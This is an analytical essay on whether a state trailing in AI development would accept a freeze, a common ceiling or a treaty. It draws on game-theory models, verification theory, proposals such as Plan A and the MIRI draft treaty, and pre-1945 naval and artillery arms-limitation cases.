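*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about individuals. Participants were paired in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps with a growing risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often.

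That result is fragile. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and it applied when both players had chosen safety in the previous round. The analysis also assumed that each extra step behind has the same effect, so it could not show whether the effect levels off. Most importantly, players had no way to agree on a slower race. The study suggests that falling behind may increase risk-taking, which could make a state keener either to escape the race or to gamble on winning it.

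Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the size of the gap would make a moratorium stable in more circumstances, though they have not modelled this. If they are right, recognising the lead could make a pause harder to sustain, contrary to the argument from belief.

### When distrust is the obstacle

Two rivals can both prefer a slowdown and still race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how this happens with a model of two firms, and they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to increase its capabilities, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

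Racing is the only stable pattern when the risk is low, while at high risk pacing is stable and racing is not. Pacing means that the trailing firm catches up while the leader eventually waits, and then both advance no faster than safety research. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, and both firms would do better by pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. The outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, and a stronger wish for a slowdown would not be enough to change it.

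Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In a second version of the model, each firm sees its rival's work only after a fixed delay, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other responds. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, while at high risk it can last however long the delay is. The two firms start level in this version, so it doesn't show how the size of a lead affects an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which firms would stop if their rivals stopped but cannot observe each other well. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will quit first.

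Poor monitoring doesn't necessarily prevent a deal. Stafford and Trager also examined a case where the laggard can do research in secret while receiving the leader's discoveries. Under some conditions the laggard would cheat, and the leader expects this and refuses to share. Under others the agreement holds even though the leader can't check for cheating, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or when accidents are likely and damaging.

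Suppose, in the worked example, that an agreement is worth 50 to the trailing state if the leader keeps it and 5 if the leader breaks it. For a state 12 months behind, raising its confidence in the leader from 50% to 90% adds 18 to its gain from agreeing. Another year of lead adds 4.2, however confident the state is. Inspections that made a broken promise easy to detect could therefore raise its willingness to agree more than a much longer lead would.

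A larger lead reduces the trust the trailing state needs. On these numbers, it would sign at parity only if it were at least 87% confident in the leader. That threshold falls to 36% with a six-month lead, 17% with a 12-month lead and 8% with a 24-month lead. A desperate state will sign with a rival it distrusts, provided that being further behind would not make a broken agreement even more harmful to it. But the leader must also trust the trailing state, and the two must agree on terms.

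## When does a larger lead make the trailing state refuse?

In the worked example so far, the agreement is worth 50 regardless of the size of the lead. That assumption fits a common ceiling but not a freeze in place, because a larger lead lowers the value of a freeze to the trailing state.

### How a freeze loses its appeal

Suppose each extra month of lead takes 2 points off the value of a freeze, so that A = 50 − 2L. If nothing else changes, the trailing state's gain becomes

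G(L) = 42 − 2L − 36 · e^(−L/6).

| Lead in months | No-deal value | Value of a freeze | Gain from a freeze | Gain from a common ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 21.2 | 38 | 16.8 | 28.8 |
| 12 | 12.9 | 26 | 13.1 | 37.1 |
| 24 | 8.7 | 2 | −6.7 | 41.3 |

The trailing state's willingness to accept the freeze peaks at a lead of about six and a half months, then falls to zero at just over 20 months, beyond which the state refuses. The first month of lead lowers the value of no deal by 5.5 and the value of the freeze by 2, so the state becomes more willing to sign. The thirteenth month lowers the value of no deal by only 0.7, because the state already has little chance of winning, but still lowers the value of the freeze by 2, so the state becomes less willing.

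China was six to nine months behind in late 2026, which is close to the peak only because of the numbers chosen for the example. If each month of lead lowered the freeze's value by only 1 point, willingness would peak at about 11 months and the state would sign at any lead below about 42 months. At 4 points a month, willingness would peak before three months and the state would refuse at leads above about eight months. The example gives a reason to expect a reversal at some lead, but doesn't establish how large that lead would be.

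The refusal at 24 months also depends on the low value given to a freeze at that lead, which is 2, compared with 10 for coming second in the race. These values imply that the trailing state's leaders would rather see their rival win a decisive advantage than stay two years behind it under a treaty. That seems odd, since a treaty that holds would prevent the decisive advantage. If a freeze is never worth less than 10, the gain at 24 months is 1.3 and the state never refuses. But any further drawback worth more than 1.3 points, such as inspections that lowered the state's payoff by 5, would make it refuse.

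A longer lead makes the trailing state less willing to agree if the lead hurts it more inside the agreement than outside it. If the value of second place also falls by a point a month until it equals the value of disaster, the gain from a freeze at 12 months is 20.6 points instead of 13.1.

A common ceiling avoids most of this. However, a state that is further behind takes longer to reach the ceiling, and if the agreement collapsed before then, it would have worked much like a freeze. A shared limit on pace is closer to a freeze because it preserves the gap in capability.

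### If the leader starts again

A trailing state also has to consider what happens if the leader later abandons the agreement. Fearon gave two main reasons why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. The other, which he called a commitment problem, is that one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, and no higher authority can hold it to its word.

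In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, a war costs each side $20 and is worth $30 to each at equal strength. Suppose one state knows that its chance of winning will drop from 50% to 5% next year. Its rival could then get $75 by fighting, and would have no reason to leave the declining state more than $25. Because the declining state can foresee this, it does better by fighting now for $30 than by accepting a promise of $50 that its rival will have no reason to keep.

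Some concessions shift the balance of power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A freeze on AI could be a concession of this kind. China would stop catching up while the United States kept its larger stock of chips. If the United States then resumed development, it would still be ahead and would have the computing power to extend its lead quickly. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

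Under a common ceiling, the trailing state needs steadily less confidence in the leader before signing as the lead grows. Under a freeze, with a broken agreement again worth 5, the confidence it needs falls from 87% at parity to 49% at six months and 37% at 12 months, then rises to 53% at 18 months. Beyond about 20 months, it refuses however confident it is. A state that is far behind will therefore risk an agreement with a rival it distrusts if the terms let it catch up, but not if they preserve the gap.

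Townhall's opinion column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) gives a second-hand account of one Chinese view of such promises. When the columnist mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is a single remark by an unnamed person, but it expresses the same doubt.

The commitment problem would be milder if the leader had its own reasons not to resume AI development. A government that halts because it fears losing control of AI has less to gain from resuming than one that signs to preserve its lead. The trailing state would still have to believe that the fear was real and that the leader's next government would share it.

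### What inspectors might see

Verification can reduce this distrust, but it can also give a rival useful information. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could exploit what it learns. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. The first state will keep its word only if

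δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is a cheating state's expected loss. S is the surplus from the deal, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt before it succeeds. The other state would notice a success at once. The right side is the cheating state's expected gain, where W is the value of being newly armed, V is the value of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. The factor δ discounts the future.

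If δ is close to 1, S is 20, λ is 10%, W − V is 60 and k is 1, the monitors need a 17% chance of catching a cheat. If successful cheating brought twice the advantage, they would need a 50% chance. An agreement to stop short of AI that gives a decisive advantage would need very good monitoring, because successful cheating would be worth so much.

A state can always provide better monitoring by letting more inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But when inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race, the inspecting state may do better by using that information than by keeping the deal. This second commitment problem leads the inspected state to refuse.

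Their clearest case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

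Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983. American officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections either, because inspectors would see secrets such as stealth technology. The two sides signed a treaty only after the Americans devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than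 endanger it.

Vaynman has since argued that the uncertainty after leadership changes or social unrest can create similar openings for arms control, according to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*. This route to an agreement doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

These cases show that fear of exposure can block an agreement, but not whether the fear grows as a state falls further behind. It might, because a weaker state may depend more on its rival not knowing how weak it is. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial inspection promised the Americans an intelligence windfall at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding weakness.

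AI inspections could show the United States how many working chips China has, which were smuggled and how its armed forces use them. But the United States, as the leader, has more technical secrets to lose, and foreign inspectors in its laboratories might narrow its lead. AI is also harder to monitor than warships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the tension between inspection and secrecy is worst when a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and both are widely used. AI seems to fit that description well.

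An independent inspectorate that reported only whether each side was complying would avoid the problem in principle, but Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it.

### What the trailing state can do instead

A state that refuses an agreement may have better options than losing the race. Anything that improves the outcome it expects without a deal makes it harder to satisfy.

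China is investing heavily in reaching the frontier of AI. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) as a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. Success would close the gap with American firms and let the party build its own rules into the resulting systems. A government with that plan may see a freeze as giving up just before its investment pays off.

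**Spying and copying.** A trailing state can steal the leader's research or train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies, though he acknowledges that little about this is public (80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded July 2026).

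If copying kept the trailing state's chance of arriving first at 20% or more, however far behind it fell, its no-deal value would never drop below 22.4. It would then start refusing a freeze at a lead of about 14 months instead of 20. Copying would be less useful for overtaking, since a state that relies on it needs someone ahead to copy. Kokotajlo argues that slowing American progress is the most effective way to slow Chinese progress.

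**Threatening the leader's projects.** A trailing state could threaten to sabotage or attack the laboratories and data centres the leader depends on. A credible threat might slow the leader without the trailing state having to accept any limits itself. But carrying it out could start a war, so the threat may add little to the no-deal value. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. A very large lead could therefore make a trailing state more likely to use force, as well as more likely to race.

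### Plan A and the offer of a tie

If a freeze would make the trailing state refuse, the obvious remedy is to offer it a way to catch up. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes such an agreement, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%.

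Plan A gives China several ways to close the gap. AI companies publish their research, including their training methods, but not the trained models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, both countries raise a shared limit on capability at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the most gifted people.

Under the plan, the United States keeps an advantage in chips, but a much smaller one. Its share of the world's AI computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would also be giving up its lead in algorithms, which he called a "serious concession" and part of the reason China might accept.

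He doesn't expect China to accept yet. He thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, so they think having no deal favours them. They might change their minds if incidents persuaded them of the danger, or if they realised that America's chip advantage would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived. Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as an "enforced tie", which would suit the losing side.

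This combines the incentive argument with a common ceiling, and it works only if China's leaders recognise the American lead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts they will. The United States may be eight months ahead in models, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other things. Its leaders may not believe that a gap of a few months could ruin them, even if it could. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up or failed to see the danger of a short gap, the argument that a deal is in its interest would be much weaker.

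Plan A also tries to solve the commitment problem. A country that broke the agreement could use all the chips it had added in the meantime. The plan therefore has each country put its new data centres within its rival's reach, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The new chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If one side cheated, the other could destroy its new computing power, and both would return roughly to where they had started.

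Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives several reasons why Plan A's pause might fail. World computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without the plan if the pause ended in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it ended in 2040, when a year of progress might take less than a day. Each country would be tempted to cheat before the other did.

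Forethought also doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. Each would be left with the chips it had kept in storage since before the deal, and China has far fewer of these. Its computing power would fall from about half the American total to a tenth. The trailing state would therefore have less reason than the leader to enforce the agreement. The leader would know this, so the commitment problem the plan was meant to solve would return.

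Forethought's suggested alternative is to stop building chips and data centres but let software improve slowly. That would make a long pause more stable and its collapse less dangerous. But it would also preserve China's disadvantage in chips, so Beijing might find it less attractive.

Washington may object to the same terms that would attract Beijing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that access to algorithms and time to catch up are the concessions most likely to make the plan unacceptable to the United States. But China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to the plan, also worries that if the plan collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race. Kokotajlo replies that negotiators can adjust the terms until both sides are satisfied, for example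 by preserving more of the American advantage in chips. In the worked example, each adjustment that preserves more of the American advantage moves the agreement back towards a freeze.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raised the opposite worry, that China might sign too readily because it could slow the United States while continuing a secret project. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. If that is right, China could gain from signing but would not gain much from cheating.

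### A treaty that stops both sides

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter agreement. MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

The draft would ban any new training run that takes more than 10^24 calculations in total and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train R1. Inspectors would monitor almost all AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, and it might last for decades. The United States and China would govern it together.

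Scher and colleagues list ceding the American technological lead among the treaty's drawbacks. The United States would give up any future lead, since neither country could train more powerful systems. But the treaty seems to freeze the existing lead, because both countries could keep using their current models and the training limit would prevent China from building equivalents of the best American ones. China might therefore demand access to those models, or permission to catch up before the limit took effect.

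The proposal depends much more on shared danger than on China's wish to escape a race it is losing. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign, but that both would act if their leaders understood the risk. Fear of extinction can make an agreement attractive even at parity. It could also lead China to accept a freeze that leaves it behind, if its leaders thought extinction far worse than second place.

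Hidden chips could still prevent a deal. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding some, which is why they want inspectors to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Smuggling would make existing chips harder to find. Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are, so it might be unable to prove that it was complying even if it wanted to.

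The restrictions on research are there because limits on large data centres would stop being enough if methods kept improving at their recent rate. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, after five years a developer could reach the same ability with less than half a percent of the original computation. But inspectors would find it much harder to check what researchers are thinking about than to count chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which could expose a good deal that has nothing to do with the treaty.

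They also acknowledge that a country could break out of the treaty quickly, because the treaty leaves existing chips intact. A trailing state would have particular reason to worry, since the leader would have far more chips to use in a breakout. Destroying the chips would give other countries more time to respond, but it would also eliminate useful AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

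### Technology in return for restraint

The leader could offer the trailing state benefits for accepting a freeze, instead of letting it catch up completely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the model for this. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. In an AI version, the leader might give the trailing state models, computing time or research in return for limits on the trailing state's own development.

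The further behind a trailing state is, the more it has to gain from technology the leader shares. Suppose the shared technology is worth 1 point to the trailing state for each month it is behind. That would offset half of the value the freeze loses for that state as the lead grows. With a 24-month lead, the state would gain 17.3 points by signing instead of losing 6.7, and it would not refuse until the lead reached about 42 months.

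The leader might stop sharing its discoveries once the trailing state had fallen too far behind to object. The discovery-sharing deal that Stafford and Trager modelled reduces that risk by having the leader share gradually, so the trailing state can resume its own research if the sharing stops. But the deal would also have to restrain the leader to serve as a mutual slowdown.

The nuclear bargain is also harder to copy for AI. A country can run a power station without building a bomb, and inspectors can check whether it is diverting the fuel. A general-purpose AI model that helps engineers and doctors may also help hackers and military planners. The leader would have to share something valuable enough to win its rival's agreement, but that wouldn't help the rival break out of the agreement later.

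China is an especially difficult partner for such a bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let it keep its nuclear weapons, along with four other powers, and it might not accept being treated as a country that gives up a technology in return for help. It also already gains a lot by copying American research, so an offer of older models would be a weak incentive. Chips would be a much stronger one because China finds them hardest to replace, but they would also help it most if it decided to race again.

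## How did trailing powers respond to arms limits before 1945?

Before 1945, Russia, Germany and Japan each considered limits on weapons in which another power was ahead. Russia called for a halt in 1898 but then bought the new weapons. Germany turned down a halt in 1912. Japan signed a treaty in 1922 that kept its fleet smaller than the American one, but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

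### Russia, 1898–99

In the 1890s French engineers found a way to absorb a field gun's recoil, so its crew no longer had to re-aim after every shot. France put the new "quick-firing" 75mm gun into mass production in 1897–98. Early prototypes had fired up to 22 rounds a minute (Stevenson 2018, *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*). Germany had just committed itself to a gun that lacked the new mechanism and fired five to nine rounds a minute. Russia's guns fired about one. Russia's first quick-firing models dated from 1900 and 1902, so its designs were roughly three to five years behind France's. It did not finish equipping its army with quick-firing guns until after 1911.

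Russia's leaders knew they were behind. In February 1898 the war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, briefed Tsar Nicholas II on the French and German guns. He estimated that quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles and its rival Austria-Hungary 100 million. Russia was already paying for a larger navy and a military build-up in East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow. Kuropatkin therefore proposed that the two empires agree not to replace their field guns for ten years and to ban any field gun firing more than three rounds a minute.

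Kuropatkin's plan would have set a common ceiling for Russia and Austria-Hungary, but it would not have restrained France or Germany, whose guns were better. The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, objected that it would put both empires at a disadvantage against everyone else, and that Germany would not let its Austrian ally agree. He also thought it almost impossible to stop an innovation from spreading. Limits on troops and budgets would be easier to monitor, and they might favour Russia because its standing army was so large. The proposal Muraviev gave to foreign diplomats on 24 August 1898 was much vaguer, calling for an international conference to halt the growth of armaments.

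Russia made the proposal partly to prevent an Austro-Hungarian lead in artillery that did not yet exist. *Peace conferences and the century of total war* (Best) gives the cost of armaments as Russia's general reason and Austria-Hungary's new guns as the particular one, and accounts of the proposal often blame those guns. But Stevenson shows that Austria-Hungary did not yet have quick-firing guns. It chose to modify its old gun, without adding a recoil brake, and had a reasonably modern one only after 1909.

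The evidence about cost is stronger. It includes Kuropatkin's estimates and a newspaper report, relayed by The Spectator in October 1898, that Russia's finance minister was "jubilant" at escaping endless demands for arms money. Best thinks the Tsar's motives were mixed. Nicholas had also come across the work of Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate who argued that modern weapons were making war ruinous for everyone, so fear of a shared disaster may have played some part.

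Other governments assumed that Russia asked for a halt to the arms race because it could not afford to keep up. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany thought so, according to *British peace activism and 'new' diplomacy* (Hucker, 2015). In January 1899, the Prussian war minister introduced a new army bill and remarked that the Tsar's proposal had convinced Germany it had nothing to fear from Russia, according to a cable in *The Czar's Disarmament Proposal* (Papers Past). Russia's request may have made it look weak without gaining any restraint in return.

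The powers that were ahead had little reason to stop. French leaders feared that their ally would deprive them of the 75mm gun and of a chance to retake Alsace-Lorraine, which France had lost to Germany in 1871. Kuropatkin had to travel to Paris to reassure them. Britain's War Office suspected a ruse to weaken the Royal Navy so that other European powers could combine against it.

By the time the conference opened at The Hague in May 1899, Russia no longer wanted to limit field guns. Its War Ministry had decided in the summer of 1898 to acquire quick-firing ones, partly because it wrongly believed that Germany already had them, and the agenda Russia circulated in January 1899 left field guns out. Russia still proposed wider limits on armaments, but on 26 June the German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, denied that armaments were crushing the nations and said that Germany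 had never been more prosperous. The Spectator reported that the project was understood to be dead. Stevenson adds that the Austro-Hungarian, British, American and French delegations privately agreed with the Germans, and that the conference soon abandoned spending limits as impractical. It passed a resolution inviting governments to study the question, and had more success setting up a court of arbitration.

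Within a few months, then, being behind had led one Russian ministry to ask everybody to stop and another to start catching up.

### Germany, 1912–13

By 1912 Germany had spent more than a decade building a battle fleet and was still well behind Britain. On 18 March Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, told the House of Commons that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts (the most powerful modern battleships) than Germany. If Germany added ships to its existing programme, Britain would build two for each extra one, so building more would leave Germany further behind.

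German leaders knew that Britain had more ships, but not all of them concluded that they had lost the race. When Britain agreed to talks early in 1912, the Kaiser took this as proof that his fleet had frightened London, and this belief gave him reason to keep up the pressure.

Britain sent its war minister, Lord Haldane, to Berlin in February 1912. The German government would discuss slower shipbuilding only as part of a political agreement. It wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany went to war on the continent, and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also hoped to gain colonies. He gave up his demand for absolute neutrality and asked for a promise that would apply only if Germany was not the aggressor. Britain refused because even this might have stopped it from helping France. Haldane had also brought home a copy of Germany's next naval law, which planned a larger expansion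 than the Admiralty had expected.

The British cabinet would promise only that Britain would not attack Germany without provocation or join others in doing so. Bethmann rejected that wording the same day Churchill spoke in Parliament.

In the same speech Churchill suggested that both countries take a year's "naval holiday", in which neither would begin any large ships. He expected Germany to begin three in 1913 otherwise, and Britain to begin five in response. If Germany had 10 dreadnoughts and Britain 16, for example, building those ships would bring the totals to 13 and 21. Germany would then have 62% of British strength, compared with 62.5% under a holiday. The holiday would therefore have saved Germany the price of three battleships without reducing its relative strength.

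Germany declined the naval holiday, which would have frozen the existing naval balance without any political concession from Britain. German leaders saw the fleet partly as a means of extracting such concessions, so halting construction would have weakened their bargaining position. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had designed the naval programme, had already persuaded the Kaiser that concessions to Britain would end in a fiasco. The Kaiser supported him against chancellors who wanted a deal.

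The Germans may also have doubted that Britain would carry out the plan. The International Churchill Society (2015) notes that the British opposition, much of the press and even some members of the government were against it. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that probably only Churchill took it seriously, although the German ambassador in London reported that Churchill was sincere.

Churchill repeated the offer in 1913. By then Germany may have been more willing to accept second place at sea. Mental Floss, a popular history source, says that Churchill's warnings and Parliament's votes for more dreadnoughts finally led Tirpitz to soften his position before a committee of the German parliament on 7 February 1913. Tirpitz claimed after the war that he had accepted a fixed ratio of six German ships to ten British. Weapons and Warfare's *Pre WWI Imperial German Navy Strategy* (2016) reports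 that the historian Robert Massie disputes this, saying that each country had simply built what it could afford.

If Tirpitz was telling the truth, Germany became more willing to accept naval limits once it recognised that Britain would not let it catch up. But as a defeated admiral, he had a strong motive to present himself as reasonable, and the two governments had signed no naval agreement by the time war began in 1914. They did settle their dispute over the Baghdad railway, and Britain supported German colonial claims in southern Africa. Germany therefore got part of what it had wanted without limiting its fleet, which gave it less reason to accept limits.

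### Japan, 1921–34

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large warship programmes. Japan's leaders knew that the United States could afford to build far more than Japan could. At the Washington Conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and a 5:5:3 ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets. According to EBSCO, the final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000 tons, or 60% of the American total.

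Kato Tomosaburo, the Japanese navy minister and chief delegate, thought a limit could benefit Japan because the United States would have to shrink its fleet and would become less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from Japan's archive of official records, gives the financial burden of the naval race and cooperation with the United States as his reasons for agreeing in principle. If the race continued, Japan could expect to spend heavily and still end up with less than 60% of American strength.

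Many Japanese naval officers disagreed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, their strategists doubted that a fleet of that size could win the battle that both countries' war plans expected, and they wanted 70%. Under the final treaty limits, the difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed.

Kato made the lower ratio acceptable by asking for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Article XIX of the treaty banned new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Japan's Kuriles. Without strong forward bases, the American and British fleets would struggle to operate near Japan early in a war. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The ban also reduced the commitment problem, because if the United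 States broke the treaty, it would have to build bases as well as ships before it could use its full strength against Japan.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, gave up little in return. He believed Congress would not pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime anyway, and The National Interest considers him right. The concession helped Japan far more than it hurt the United States. Some Americans thought Hughes had conceded too much. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reproduces one critic's claim that the argument over the ratio was "a cloud of dust" hiding Japan's real objective.

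The Americans also knew how much Japan would concede. Herbert Yardley's "Black Chamber", a codebreaking bureau funded by the State Department and the army, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages between the delegations and their governments, according to the U.S. Army. In a cable of 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates to fall back from 70% to 65% if they had to. As a last resort they could accept 60%, provided they obtained a guarantee on Pacific defences, and these were essentially the final terms.

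In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, a stronger state that had read its rival's instructions could offer just over $10 instead of $30. Hughes might have insisted on 60% even without reading the cables, so the cables do not prove that codebreaking determined the ratio. But they show why a trailing state might hide its willingness to agree, and why its public statements are a poor guide to what it would accept.

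Kato overruled the officers who protested. According to 1914-1918-online, he argued that Japan needed the treaty for its finances and its relations with the United States. He was both navy minister and a full admiral, which must have made him harder to defy, but he died in 1923.

Some Japanese naval officers continued to oppose the treaty. In 1930 the London treaty extended the limits to smaller warships, and many officers believed civilian politicians had overridden the navy to accept it. Later that year a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, which damaged relations with the United States. In 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi.

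When the naval powers held new talks in 1934, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum tonnage for itself, Britain and the United States instead of a fixed ratio. The other two refused, and on 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

The size of the American lead does not easily explain Japan's decision to leave the treaty. The United States had not built all the ships the treaty allowed, while Japan had stayed close to its limit, so the actual gap between the fleets was smaller than the treaty permitted. That may have made inferiority harder for Japan to accept. But in March 1934 Congress had authorised the navy to build up to its full treaty strength, and American industry could build far more if the treaty ended. In 1940, after Japan had left the treaty, Congress approved a 70% expansion of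 the fleet, and Japan faced the wider gap that Kato had feared.

### Why similar ratios led to different choices

Germany in 1912 and Japan in 1921 were offered similar terms. Churchill's policy would have left Germany with 62.5% of British strength, and the Washington Treaty gave Japan 60% of American strength. Germany refused, while Japan accepted but rejected the same ratio twelve years later. The size of the lead cannot explain these differences by itself, but three cases, each with different weapons and politics, are too few to show how willingness to accept limits changes as the lead grows.

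Leaders' expectations about the race explain more of how trailing powers responded. Kato expected Japan to fall further behind without a treaty. German leaders in 1912 still hoped that shipbuilding would win them a political agreement, and Tirpitz appears to have become more flexible as that hope faded. This fits the argument that a trailing state becomes more willing to sign as its prospects without a deal worsen, but only if its leaders recognise the other side's lead.

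A trailing state's willingness to accept limits also depended on what it got in return. Concessions work best when they matter much more to the trailing state than to the leader. Japan obtained a limit on fortifications that the United States could easily grant. In 1912, Germany wanted a promise of neutrality that Britain could not give without endangering its ties with France, and nobody found another concession large enough.

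The form of the limit can matter too. In 1815, after the War of 1812, the United States proposed that it and Britain restrict their warships on the Great Lakes. According to *The Limitation of Armaments* (Wehberg, 1921), their 1817 agreement allowed each side one small armed vessel on Lake Ontario and two on the upper lakes. This gave the United States, whose navy was far smaller overall, a local version of the common ceiling Japan would later demand. Britain could accept because the limits did not cover its ocean fleet. The powers ahead of Japan in 1934 had no such reassurance, since the limit Japan wanted would have covered their main fleets.

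Cost is the most obvious rival explanation. Russia and Japan both wanted relief from an expensive race, and either might have wanted it even without being behind. But a lead also affects budgets, because the trailing state has to pay to catch up. Expense was not decisive for Russia either. Its finance minister told the Germans that it could afford to rearm, and it later bought quick-firing guns. A state may propose a halt to save money and still spend it when its rivals refuse.

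*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) argues that arms control typically ratifies decisions states have already made. The American promise not to fortify Guam fits that description fairly well. If the shipbuilding limits do too, Japan sacrificed less by accepting them than it seems. But the treaty also changed existing plans, since the signatories scrapped capital ships they were already building. Congress might have stopped funding some of the American ships anyway, but the treaty made the reductions mutual, as Kato wanted.

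Domestic politics probably explains more of Japan's reversal than the naval balance does. Kato had the rank to impose a ratio on his officers, while his successors worked amid political violence and faced a navy that increasingly rejected the ratio. In Germany, Bethmann wanted an agreement more than Tirpitz did, but the Kaiser sided with Tirpitz. The trailing state's willingness to agree depended on which officials prevailed as well as on how far behind it was.

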